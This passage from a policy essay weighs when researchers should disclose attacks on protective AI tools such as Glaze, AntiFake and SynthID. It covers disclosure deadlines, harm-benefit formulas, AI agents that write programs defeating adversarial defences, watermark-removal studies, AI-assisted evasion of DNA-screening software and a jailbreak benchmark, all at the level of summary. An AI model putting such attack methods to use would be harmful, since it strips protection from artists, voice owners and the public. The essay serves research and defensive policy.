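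Even so, Tor may have waited too long to warn people. It removed the relays on 4 July but didn't tell users of hidden services to assume they were affected until 26 days later. The developers needed some of that time to understand the attack and prepare the fix, and an early announcement might have prompted someone else to look for the flaw. But they could have told people running hidden services to consider moving them, without explaining how the attack worked.

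CERT had less excuse for its silence. Felten noted that CERT was still withholding information from the public after Tor had fixed the flaw, and asked what data the researchers had gathered, who had received it and how they were protecting it. The answers would have given an attacker little help, but they could have shown someone who had used a hidden service that spring whether she needed to worry about being arrested.

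## Rules for disclosing software flaws and how far they carry over

CERT, whose researchers were involved in the attack on Tor, also runs CERT/CC, a center that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes this work as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until nobody is left to tell. The rules that developed around this work mostly assume that someone can repair the flaw, but for many protective tools nobody can.

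### From secrecy to deadlines

Armies once protected even critical communications by hiding how their systems worked, according to *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can learn from computer security. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later made the same point: "The enemy knows the system being used."

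Software companies were slow to accept public disclosure of flaws. In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers shared the flaws they found through email lists such as Bugtraq, and some companies responded with legal threats. Publishing everything at once, known as full disclosure, warned users but also told attackers about a flaw before anyone could fix it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the company first and publishes after a delay.

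The delay before publication needs a limit, or a company could put off the repair forever. In October 2000, CERT/CC announced on Bugtraq that it would publish flaws 45 days after receiving a report, whether or not a fix existed (CERT/CC 2000). Government Technology reported that CERT/CC still refused to publish exploits, which are working programs that take advantage of a flaw. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* explains that without a responsible way to publish flaws, people who find them often feel they have to go public to force the company to act.

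CERT/CC still allows 45 days, while Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90. The table compares their current terms, and its second column draws on Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual time from report to publication | 45 days | 90 days |
| If the company has no fix by then | Publishes anyway | Publishes anyway |
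| Reasons to publish sooner | Evidence of attacks, or an especially serious threat | Attackers already use the flaw (7 days), others have published it, or the company asks |
| Reasons to wait longer | The fix requires changes to a standard or the core of an operating system | Delay would help prevent very widespread harm (five exceptions in 12 years) |

Project Zero publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the company, even if the company releases a fix sooner. Since 2025 it has also published a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw, naming the company and the product. Willis (2025) introduced these notices because a fix often has to pass from one company to another before it reaches users. The notices leave out technical details and attack code, according to The Record.

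*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to set up a process for coordinated disclosure, and that US regulators expect one from makers of medical devices.

### Evidence on repairs and attacks

Supporters of deadlines expect them to speed up repairs. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, states that disclosure practices have in many cases shortened the time between finding a flaw and fixing it, but it gives no figures. CERT/CC also cites its own experience rather than a measurement.

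Critics worry that publishing flaws leads to attacks. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 report in which the security company Rapid7 found that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure.

That figure shows how fast attackers can move, but it covers only widely exploited flaws. Suppose researchers disclose 1,000 flaws in a year and attackers widely exploit 50 of them, 26 within a day. Attacks would have followed within a day for 52% of the exploited flaws, which fits Rapid7's description, but for only 2.6% of all disclosed flaws. Some of those attackers may also have known about the flaw before anyone published it. Measuring how many attacks publication causes would require comparing published flaws with similar ones that stayed secret, and secret flaws are hard to count.

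### Shorter deadlines in 2026

Until November 2026, a company that met Project Zero's 90-day deadline got another 30 days before publication so that users could install the update. Silvanovich (2026) explains in *Policy and Disclosure* why the team dropped the extra month. Attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the delay gave users a "false sense of secrecy". The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and others are increasingly likely to find the same ones.

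The risk that an attacker finds a flaw before publication depends on the length of the delay:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance that an attacker finds the flaw in any one month and n is the number of months. If q is 5%, the chance over three months is 14%. If AI raises q to 30%, it is 66% over three months and 30% over one. A long delay then mainly keeps the flaw from users, because an attacker will probably find it anyway.

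Project Zero plans to cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. It didn't shorten the deadline immediately because companies warned that doing so would expose flaws they had not yet learned to fix quickly. They also feared that some companies would stop trying to meet the deadline, or would neglect more serious flaws that had no deadline.

Three days after Project Zero's announcement, Anthropic cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives the same reason, that AI makes rediscovery more likely.

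Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that developers owed researchers a quick response because researchers provided scarce insight and kept it confidential. Developers and attackers can now both get that insight from an AI model, and the hard part is working out which reported flaws are real. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Anil Madhavapeddy similarly argues that AI agents can build exploits from public clues in open-source projects.

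Others want people to stay in charge of the process. In *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post on the blog of the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues that AI's speed can't replace human judgment and trust. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI lets a program's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

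If AI also helps copyists find ways past Glaze or AntiFake, keeping a flaw secret will protect users for less time than it used to. But a shorter disclosure deadline can speed up a fix only if the flaw can be fixed.

### Who should receive the report

Coordinated disclosure starts with a message to whoever is responsible for the product. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), several of whom worked at CERT/CC, explored how this would work for machine learning in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*. They asked what would happen if weaknesses in machine-learning methods received CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers that companies use to track software flaws.

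Their main example was gradient descent, a standard way to train neural networks. CERT/CC had already published a note warning that attackers can make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers. But nobody owns gradient descent or keeps a list of the products that depend on it. When the researchers tried to rate the weakness on the usual severity scale, it scored 10 out of 10, which they suspected was a problem with the scale.

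Spring and colleagues also described a "zero notification paradigm" in which researchers who attack machine learning tended to publish without first warning the people who developed or used the method. This is understandable when the weakness is in a mathematical technique and there is no obvious person to warn, but harder to defend when the same weakness affects a product that people rely on. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that this practice would clash with the custom of warning first.

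With protective tools, it is sometimes clear whom to notify and sometimes not. Hönig and colleagues knew whom to contact about Glaze, and anyone who breaks SynthID can contact Google. But the attack that uses general image models may affect many more tool makers than the six that Pleimling and colleagues notified, and apparently none of those six replied.

### Whether a repair exists and reaches users

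Lohn and Hoffman expected repairs for machine-learning flaws to be slow, expensive and incomplete. They describe a competition to build an image classifier that small perturbations couldn't fool. The winning entry's accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, even though its developers had trained it on more than a billion additional images. Perturbations still fooled it more than half the time. Defending a system against one kind of attack can also make it more vulnerable to another.

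This helps the makers of Glaze and AntiFake, whose tools work only because models are easy to mislead. However, purification removes the tools' perturbations before the image or audio reaches the model, and tool makers have found no lasting fix. Glaze 2.1 was a partial fix aimed at one particular attack.

Some organisations see no reason to disclose a flaw that can't be fixed. The British government doesn't disclose flaws in software that is no longer supported or is "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one of many flaws brings no benefit. Lohn and Hoffman point out that applying this logic to machine learning would leave users unaware of a wide range of risks. They recommend that disclosures include more information for the users who accept the risk, since the developer may have few options. This advice suits protective tools particularly well, because an artist can stop posting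 new work even if the Glaze team can't fix the tool.

Lent and colleagues discuss a harder case, which Kohno and colleagues devised in 2023. Researchers find a flaw in an implanted medical device whose manufacturer has gone out of business. Telling the patients would respect their right to make decisions about their own bodies, but it would also worry them about a flaw they may be unable to do anything about. An artist is in an easier position because she can change what she does next without having surgery.

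Even a good repair only helps people who install it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 hit Britain's health service particularly hard because it still used Windows XP, an old system with no available patch. Users of hosted deepfake detectors don't have to install repairs themselves, but Glaze users do.

The rules also assume that a repair released before publication will keep most users safe. But a repair can't protect pictures and recordings that someone has already downloaded, however long the deadline is. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. An update can't recover stolen passwords, but people can change them, which a reporter can't do with her voice. Withdrawing a tool, as Haystack's makers did, also prevents only future harm.

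Even when no repair is possible, a notice period lets the tool maker check the result, test the attack on the latest version and prepare a warning for users. These tasks should take weeks rather than months, so the usual reason for a 90-day delay largely disappears.

### When a disclosure needs working attack code

CERT refused to publish exploits in 2000, but Lohn and Hoffman recommended in 2022 that disclosures of machine-learning flaws include them more often. A security team can usually tell from a version number whether ordinary software has a known flaw. But AI systems often adapt to each user, so two copies of the same product can have different flaws, and the team may have to run the exploit to find out whether a particular copy is vulnerable.

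They also thought releasing an exploit was less dangerous for machine learning than for ordinary software because attacks on machine learning often failed outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from image-recognition software in most video frames, but the launcher is exposed if the pattern fails in one frame, from one angle.

The first argument applies to Glaze, which protects some styles much better than others. An average success rate is little help to a cartoonist who wants to know how well her own work is protected. She would learn a good deal by running the attack on that work and training an imitation model. Most artists couldn't do this themselves, but the Glaze team or an independent laboratory could do it for them.

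The second argument fails for most attacks on protective tools. The owner of the missile launcher gets one chance and can't see whether the pattern is working, but someone copying a style or a voice can keep trying in private and use only the best result. An attack that works 40% of the time may therefore be nearly as useful as one that always works.

Giving the code only to people who need it for testing, as the LightShed team tried to do, can satisfy both considerations. Lohn and Hoffman's recommendation therefore supports giving working code to a tool maker, but it is a poor reason to post that code on a public website.

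### What researchers report in their papers

Lent and colleagues examined 80 papers, peer-reviewed between 2019 and 2024, on attacking and defending language software. They checked whether each paper discussed ethics, mentioned notifying developers, and included a link that led to code.

Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and only 37% mentioned possible misuse. None reported coordinated disclosure. For 36% there was no usable public code, because the paper offered none, the link was dead or the repository was empty.

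Lent and colleagues consider the missing code a problem because attackers will take the time to rebuild a method, while busy defenders may not. This is plausible for a company defending its own software, but less convincing for protective tools, because most of their users can't run the code and their makers can ask for a private copy.

The lack of coordinated disclosure is also less alarming than it appears, because many of the papers attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves, or older ones such as Google's BERT that were no longer state of the art. Some researchers may also have contacted a developer without saying so. But Lent and colleagues found the same lack of reported disclosure in papers that attacked newer commercial models, where there was clearly a company to tell.

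Lent and colleagues praise a 2024 paper by a team that included Nicholas Carlini, who had attacked deepfake detectors four years earlier. The team found a way to extract part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI and published only after the company had responded. Lent and colleagues recommend giving notice 60 to 90 days before publication, mentioning the notice in the paper, and explaining any decision to withhold code.

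### What conferences ask for

Conferences can enforce disclosure practices because researchers need conferences to publish their work. A working group of the Computing Research Association recommended in July 2024 that they do so. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) suggests asking researchers to explain either how they are disclosing a flaw, or why they aren't and what else they are doing to reduce harm.

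The 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy recommended that researchers tell affected companies about a flaw 45 to 90 days before publication, citing the policies of CERT/CC and Project Zero. Researchers could submit a paper before notifying the companies, as long as they described their plans for disclosure.

USENIX Security, where the LightShed team presented its work in 2025, had stricter rules that year. It expected researchers to report flaws as soon as they found them. If they had not done so before submission and gave no convincing reason, the conference could reject the paper or demand changes. Every paper also had to include an ethics section that considered possible harm from publishing the work as well as from carrying it out.

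These rules suit a flaw that a company can fix. Cranor and colleagues add that researchers may sometimes be right to withhold certain results until someone has resolved the problem. Applied strictly to Fawkes or Glaze, that advice could mean never publishing, and users would never learn that the protection fails. Conferences also have little control over preprint archives, where researchers can post a paper before any committee has read it. Cranor and colleagues call responsible practice on these sites a "work in progress".

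### A disclosure process for AI flaws

Cattell and colleagues proposed a disclosure process designed for AI. They define a flaw as unexpected behaviour that falls outside the developer's stated intent and scope for the system. The developer would have to publish both, including performance figures where possible. Someone who found a flaw would submit examples that an automatic system could check. If the developer rejected the report, the person could appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data without publishing it. The automatic system would also repeat the test later, because a flaw fixed in one version may return in the next.

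Several disputes over protective tools would have been easier to settle this way. A panel could have run Aloshdenny's program against Google's detector and reported how many watermarks survived. Repeated testing would have given artists a success rate for Glaze 2.1 and each later version.

The developer writes the description of what the system is supposed to do. Cattell and colleagues intend it to exclude known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year, and one of their examples excludes a known way to mislead an image model. A tool maker could exclude purification on the same basis. The weakness would then be on record, but researchers could no longer report it as a flaw, and an artist would learn of it only if she read the exclusions. To limit such gaps, Cattell and colleagues propose widening the description to cover any use that enough people make of a system. That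 would help if artists used a tool for a purpose its maker hadn't planned, but it wouldn't oblige the maker to promise protection against every attack.

### The case for openness and its limits

*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* concedes that if two systems are equally well built, attackers will need longer to understand the one whose developer hides how it works. Relying on that secrecy is dangerous because a flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and users of a secretive product can't tell how much of their safety depends on nobody looking for flaws. Published attacks also teach other developers what to avoid, especially when a paper explains the cause of a failure and suggests a remedy.

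The same paper recommends that developers publish a threat model, which states which attacks a system should withstand and which it won't. This would be useful for protective tools even if nobody ever repaired them. Developers of a voice-protection program could state that it hinders particular cloning programs but fails against purification. A radio reporter could then decide what to do without understanding the techniques involved.

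The part about repair carries over less easily. The paper cites the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the flaws promptly. Cryptographers can publish a design because its users have secret keys, and a user whose key leaks can choose a new one. Once a mimic has downloaded a picture treated with Glaze, the artist has no key to change.

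Secrecy doesn't protect that picture well either, since LightShed was built without Glaze's source code. The artist still gains from learning that such attacks work, but much less from the release of a finished removal program if neither she nor the tool maker can use it to improve the protection.

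## When publishing does more good than harm

A disclosure deadline is little help to a researcher who has found a flaw that nobody can repair. She has to judge whether people will be better off if she publishes. In a simple comparison, publishing does net good if

N · r · a > M · (1 − c) · h + L

The left side is the gain from publishing. N is the number of users, r is the share who hear the warning, and a is the harm each of those people avoids by hearing it. The right side is the loss from publishing. M is the number of misusers who would use the method if they had it, c is the share of them who already have it, and h is the harm each one does with it. L is the protection lost when users abandon a tool that still partly worked.

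### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a tool has 100,000 users. A warning reaches 20% of them, and each person it reaches avoids 5 units of harm, so the gain is 100,000 units. If they had the method, 1,000 misusers would each use it to do 200 units of harm. If none of them has it yet, publishing causes a loss of 200,000 units and does net harm. If 80% already have it, publishing gives it to only 200 more, so the loss is 40,000 units and publishing does net good. The gain and loss are equal when 50% of misusers already have the method. These figures assume that L is zero.

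The break-even share changes a lot with the number of users who hear the warning.

| Users who hear the warning | Gain | Share of misusers who must already have the method to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25,000 | 87.5% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 75% |
| 20% | 100,000 | 50% |
| 40% | 200,000 | 0% |

L can also change the answer. Suppose 80% of the misusers already have the method, but 10,000 of the warned users uninstall a tool that would still have spared each of them 6 units of harm. That adds 60,000 to the loss, raising it from 40,000 to 100,000, which cancels the gain.

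There is no agreed way to weigh a lost commission against a prison sentence. In a case like Haystack, one arrested dissident could outweigh everything else. Comparing harms is useful mainly for identifying which guesses a decision depends on.

### Shevlane and Dafoe on attack and defence

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Both sides of the resulting debate borrowed arguments from software security. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them objected that delays in disclosing software flaws often last only about a month.

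Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubted that publishing AI research is comparable to disclosing software flaws. Attackers can often find a software flaw themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates spread the patch. But much misuse of AI exploits ordinary habits that nobody can patch, such as recognising a chief executive by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

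They argue that publication helps misusers most when they are skilled enough to apply the research but not to have discovered it themselves, a range they call the "Goldilocks zone". For noisy upscaling, that range would include a copyist who could follow the paper but would never have thought of the method. Releasing code or a trained model widens the range to include people with less skill or money.

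A researcher should therefore compare harm and good separately for each thing she might release. In the invented example, suppose 200 misusers could carry out the attack from the paper alone, and another 400 could if they also had code. Publishing the paper would do 40,000 units of harm and 100,000 units of good. Releasing the code as well would add 80,000 units of harm and probably warn nobody who hadn't already heard, so publishing both would do more harm than good.

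To judge how much publishing helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all its users at once. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible.

The case for publishing an attack on a protective tool is stronger than for publishing a program that writes fake news, because the tool's users can often change what they post even if there is no technical fix.

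Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument that publishing is justified because someone else would soon publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They rightly still consider the chance that misusers will find the method on their own, because a norm among researchers can't stop them.

### Whether users hear and act

Nobody appears to have measured how many users hear that a protective tool has failed. The closest evidence concerns data breaches. In *Awareness, Intention, (In)Action*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues surveyed 413 people and showed those affected up to three breaches that had exposed their data. The participants had not known about 74% of these breaches. In *What breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia used the browsing records of 303 people to study how often they read about security incidents, and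 likewise found a "bleak" picture.

Awareness could be even lower among users of protective tools. The law often requires companies to notify people after a breach, and participants who knew about one had mostly heard from the company or from a third-party service. The makers of a free download may have no way to contact its users. But someone who spends hours running each picture through a program probably follows news about it more closely than most people follow news about an old online account.

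Many people who hear a warning don't act on it. Bhagavatula and colleagues examined real password data from 249 people to see what they did after a breach. Only around a third usually changed their passwords, according to Slashdot's *After a Breach, Users Rarely Change Their Passwords, Study Finds* (2020). Mayer and colleagues questioned 108 of their participants again about six months later and found a sizable gap between what people had intended to do and what they reported doing. Some had forgotten, and others didn't care, thought it took too much effort or felt resigned.

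If only a third of the warned users in the invented example acted, the gain would fall to about 33,000 and the break-even share would rise to 83%. The share who act could be lower among artists, because an illustrator who stops posting may lose clients, while changing a password takes only a minute.

Downloads of Glaze kept rising after the 2024 attack, which could mean that few artists gave it up and that the resulting loss was small. But if artists kept using it because they hadn't heard about the attack, the gain from publishing it was small too.

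### Misuse after publication

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, which used records from 11 million computers to identify 18 software flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000. That figure is a poor guide to the average flaw because it is the largest increase in a small group of flaws that attackers already found useful.

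More recent evidence is less alarming. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of large US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that these companies more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to companies in China and Russia that couldn't use the model. The number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. Because the companies fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, and apparently found many of them before attackers did, the result is weak evidence about flaws that stay unfixed, as many in protective tools do.

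Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw...* that, by Google's count, exploitations across the industry almost doubled while disclosures were also rising. We can't conclude from those figures that publication caused the increase, because AI also helps attackers find unpublished flaws.

Even for software, researchers often don't know when attacks began. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, 2,401 were just the day a catalog listed the flaw. In their first measurement, 40% of the dates came from a data source that had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. Anyone using such dates could conclude, without evidence, that attacks quickly follow publication.

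No comparable catalog appears to exist for copied styles or cloned voices. If style mimicry increased after Hönig and colleagues published their attack in June 2024, cheaper and better image models could just as well have caused the increase.

### How long secrecy lasts

Before AI models could find flaws, some flaws stayed secret for years. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined flaws that their finders had kept private. On average, 6.9 years passed between discovery and public disclosure, according to RAND's press release, as quoted by Flashpoint. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, estimated that a second person independently found 12.7% of the flaws in their data. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of these rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

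Different people now seem to find the same flaw much more often. In April 2026 Willy Tarreau, a programmer who handles reports of Linux flaws, described daily duplicate reports as "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups were reporting the same Linux flaw within the few days it took to add a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that people reported perhaps a third of the valid security flaws in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once.

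Linux now requires people to publicly report flaws they find with AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list...* People also need less skill to find a flaw. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. More than 40,000 websites used the affected program.

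A hint can be enough for someone to find a flaw. In August, Willison (2026) reported that a project run by the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy shared a patch for discussion, and within about ten minutes someone was probing his website for the flaw. Madhavapeddy, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, says his own AI agents could find the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about". If this is also true of protective tools, experts who announce a failure but withhold the method will gain less time than they did with Haystack in 2010.

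### AI systems that devise attacks

Finding a flaw in ordinary code is a different task from working out how to remove a perturbation. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. It contains 51 implementations of defences meant to stop small perturbations from fooling image classifiers. An AI agent was given each defence's description and code and had to write a program that defeated it. In March 2025 the best agent defeated 21% of the defences.

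In the final version of the study, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), the strongest combination of agents defeated 37% of the defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet defeated 13% and the newer Claude Opus 4 defeated 30%. These defences protect models from perturbations meant to mislead them, whereas Glaze uses perturbations to mislead a model. But breaking either kind of protection requires studying how it works and writing a program to get around it, and AI agents are improving at that.

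AI may also make each publication more useful to misusers. In the March 2025 tests, giving an agent a paper that explained a published attack didn't significantly improve its results. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised better attacks on language models than more than 30 published methods, but they did much worse without a library of those methods to build on. The two studies used different tasks, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a misuser who doesn't understand a paper may soon be able to give it to an agent that can apply it. The two most successful agents in *Claudini* also arrived at the same idea independently, so an attack may not stay secret for long once many people set agents to work on the same tool.

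Attacks on watermarks have also come in quick succession. *DeMark* (2026) in January, Cao and colleagues in August and *ProxyEraseAgent* (2026) in October each presented a way to remove image watermarks without knowing how a particular mark works. *ProxyEraseAgent* uses an automated agent that chooses its next step from the results so far. In *DeMark*, three possible repairs all failed. Because these researchers could read earlier work, their results don't show how quickly misusers would have found such methods if nobody had published any.

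Fast rediscovery is a good argument for publishing when misusers are likely to find the flaw without users hearing about it. The invented example shows why, assuming that none of the misusers has the method yet and that all gains and losses accrue evenly over two years. If the misusers find the method themselves after six months and keep quiet, silence prevents only 50,000 units of harm, while a warning now is still worth 100,000, so publishing does net good. But if another researcher would publish after six months, users would get their warning then. Publishing now would gain them only an extra 25,000 units, against the same loss of 50,000, so it would do net harm.

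### The cases compared

The table compares the cases by whether the tool's maker can fix it, whether past uses stay exposed, what other options users have, and what people who might misuse the attack already had.

| Case | Repair | Past uses | Users' alternatives | What misusers already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes and LowKey | Lasts only until recognition models improve | Stay exposed | Post fewer photos | Newer recognition models, in time |
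| Glaze (noisy upscaling) | Partial | Stay exposed | Hold back new work | The parts, but perhaps not the idea |
| Nightshade (LightShed) | None announced | Stay exposed | Hold back new work | The tool itself, to train a remover |
| Mist (general image models) | None known; attempts on two other schemes failed | Stay exposed | Hold back new work | The models |
| AntiFake | None announced | Stay exposed | Few for people who must speak in public | An older method that got 40 to 45% of clones through |
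| Hosted deepfake detectors | Possible for known attacks | Users can check files again | Expert review, other evidence | Trial and error |
| SynthID | Partial | A better decoder may help | Original files, camera records | Image models that can remove marks; forgery unproven |
| Haystack | None quickly; makers withdrew it | Possibly exposed | Other tools, such as Tor | Copies of the program to examine |
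| Tor | Fixed in July 2014 | Stay exposed | Move hidden services | An attack already running for five months |

Publishing probably did more good than harm for Fawkes and for the basic finding about AntiFake, because attackers could get past both tools without the new attacks, and a warning could still change what some users posted. The case for releasing the trained models from the AntiFake study is weaker, since few users could do anything with them.

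Glaze is harder to judge. It has so many users that warning even a small share of them could do a lot of good, but nobody knows how many misusers tried noisy upscaling because of the paper, so it's unclear whether publication helped overall. Releasing the code needed its own justification, because the paper was enough to warn artists.

A short delay before publishing an attack does less harm for a hosted detector than for Glaze, provided that the company uses the time to fix the flaw. Haystack's users could act on the warning alone, so publishing the technical details would probably have done more harm with no added benefit.

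### Users without an alternative

Some users can't act on a warning. A radio reporter who learns that AntiFake fails still has to go on air the next morning. Shevlane and Dafoe argue similarly about fake text that letting people "decide for themselves" does little to empower them if none of their options is good. If only a quarter of the warned users in the invented example could act on the warning, the gain would fall to 25,000. Publishing would then do net harm unless at least 87.5% of the misusers already had the method.

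This is a serious objection to releasing a detailed attack on a tool whose users have no other option, but a weaker one to telling people that the tool fails, because people who don't use it may be able to act on the warning. The reporter's bank could stop accepting her voice as proof of identity, and her employer could require a second check before sending money. The harm the bank and employer avoid should count as a gain from publishing.

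People who haven't yet posted anything have more choices than existing users. If a tool is still attracting new users, a warning may do most of its good after the news coverage ends, as long as people see it before they install the tool.

### Misusers who keep quiet

Supporters of publication can argue that secrecy about a flaw mainly protects well-equipped attackers, who can find it themselves and have no reason to reveal it. Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 software flaws that attackers used for an average of 312 days before the flaws were disclosed. A government or a face recognition company could likewise exploit a flaw in a protective tool, and the tool's users would keep taking risks because they didn't know about the flaw.

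This objection is strongest when a few capable misusers do most of the harm. Suppose ten agencies in the invented example would do 15,000 units of harm each and 990 other misusers would do about 50 each. If only the agencies already have the method, c is 1% when it counts misusers, but the agencies account for about 75% of the possible harm. Publishing would newly enable about 50,000 units of harm, half the gain from the warning. When misusers differ this much, c should therefore measure the share of possible harm that comes from those who already have the method.

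Shevlane and Dafoe warn against the opposite mistake of considering only the most capable misusers. If most people copying an illustrator's style are individuals with little technical skill, a large AI company's ability to defeat Glaze is a poor reason to give those individuals a program that defeats it.

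## Proposed norms for researchers, tool makers and conferences

A researcher who has just broken a protective tool rarely knows how many misusers already have the method or how many users a warning would reach. She has a reason to make guesses that favour publishing, because a stronger attack with public code makes a better paper, while the tool's maker has a reason to make guesses that favour withholding. Shared norms would settle the ordinary cases before either of them has a stake in the outcome.

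### Test without exposing users

Researchers should not test an attack on people who depend on the tool. Those people can't undo the exposure, and researchers can't control what happens to the data they collect. In the attack on Tor, the research data was subpoenaed and used as evidence in a criminal case.

This norm is hard to apply to hosted detectors and SynthID, because outsiders can test them only on the live service. But someone who tests them by uploading 20 of her own pictures endangers nobody. USENIX Security asks researchers who test a live service without consent to consider the burden on the company and its other users, look for other methods and keep the experiment small. The conference adds in its 2026 call for papers that similar past experiments don't automatically justify a new one.

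Laboratory tests can miss things that happen only with real users. A researcher can often catch more of them by testing with volunteers or her own accounts, and she can report the remaining uncertainty. An estimate that is off by a few percentage points does much less damage than a list of dissidents' internet addresses.

### Tell the maker first, and set a date

The researcher should tell the maker privately and name a publication date. If no lasting repair is expected, 30 days should be enough to check the result and prepare a warning. The 60 to 90 days that Lent and colleagues recommend make more sense when a repair would protect people. Even a short exchange can help, as when the Glaze team corrected its own first tests after the attackers shared their code.

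Some tool makers ask for more time before an attack is published. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) presents a way to check whether someone has adapted an AI model to produce child sexual abuse material, without generating any. The team asks people who find a way around the check to report it privately, and encourages them to publish once all current users have the patch. This is reasonable if only a few organisations run the check, though a final date would prevent one slow organisation from delaying publication indefinitely. Glaze could never meet this condition, because nobody can patch the pictures that other people have already downloaded.

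A very dangerous flaw with a good fix can justify a longer delay before publication. The Paraphrase Project studied software that screens genetic sequences for dangerous proteins. In October 2023, its team wrote a technical report on using AI to evade this screening. Its main study, published in *Science* in 2025, showed that updated software could flag the altered sequences. A two-year delay would be far too long for a flaw in a tool that protects an artist's style.

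When nobody answers a researcher's report, Lent and colleagues suggest contacting other affected parties, such as the platforms that host a model. For widespread flaws, USENIX Security suggests contacting a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The researcher should keep the planned publication date while trying these contacts. If each further day of using the tool could get someone arrested, as the experts feared with Haystack, the researcher should warn the public at once.

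Fixed deadlines are hardest on small volunteer projects. Three volunteers with day jobs may be unable to redesign a tool in a month, and AI may lead to several reports arriving at once. Giving them longer would leave their users exposed for longer, so it is better to reduce the work. *Evaluation without Generation* asks for a description of the flaw and its immediate impact, a working demonstration, and the researcher's publication plans. The researcher could also draft a warning for users, so that the volunteers would only need to check the facts and post it, without promising a new version.

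### Publish the failure and the strength of the evidence

A researcher should publish the fact that a tool fails, whatever else she withholds. Users can't see the failure themselves, and people who haven't installed the tool yet need to know too. She should also report which versions she tested, how many pictures or recordings she used, and who judged the results. Readers couldn't tell whom to believe about Aloshdenny's SynthID tool without such details.

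USENIX Security reminds researchers that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice. The hardest case for this norm is a tool that hides someone from a violent former partner and has withstood every attack except an obscure one. Even saying that the tool fails might prompt the former partner to look for the method. The researcher could wait while the maker contacts users privately, and then announce the failure without hinting at its cause. But permanent silence would rely on nobody else finding the attack, while new users kept trusting the tool. As AI systems get better at devising attacks, someone else becomes more likely to find it.

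### Match the detail to the uplift

The next decision is how much of the method to release. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sets out detailed rules for a related problem. The benchmark measures how well AI systems resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit content a system would normally refuse to produce. In tests of eight systems whose models anyone can download, known jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11% to 19%.

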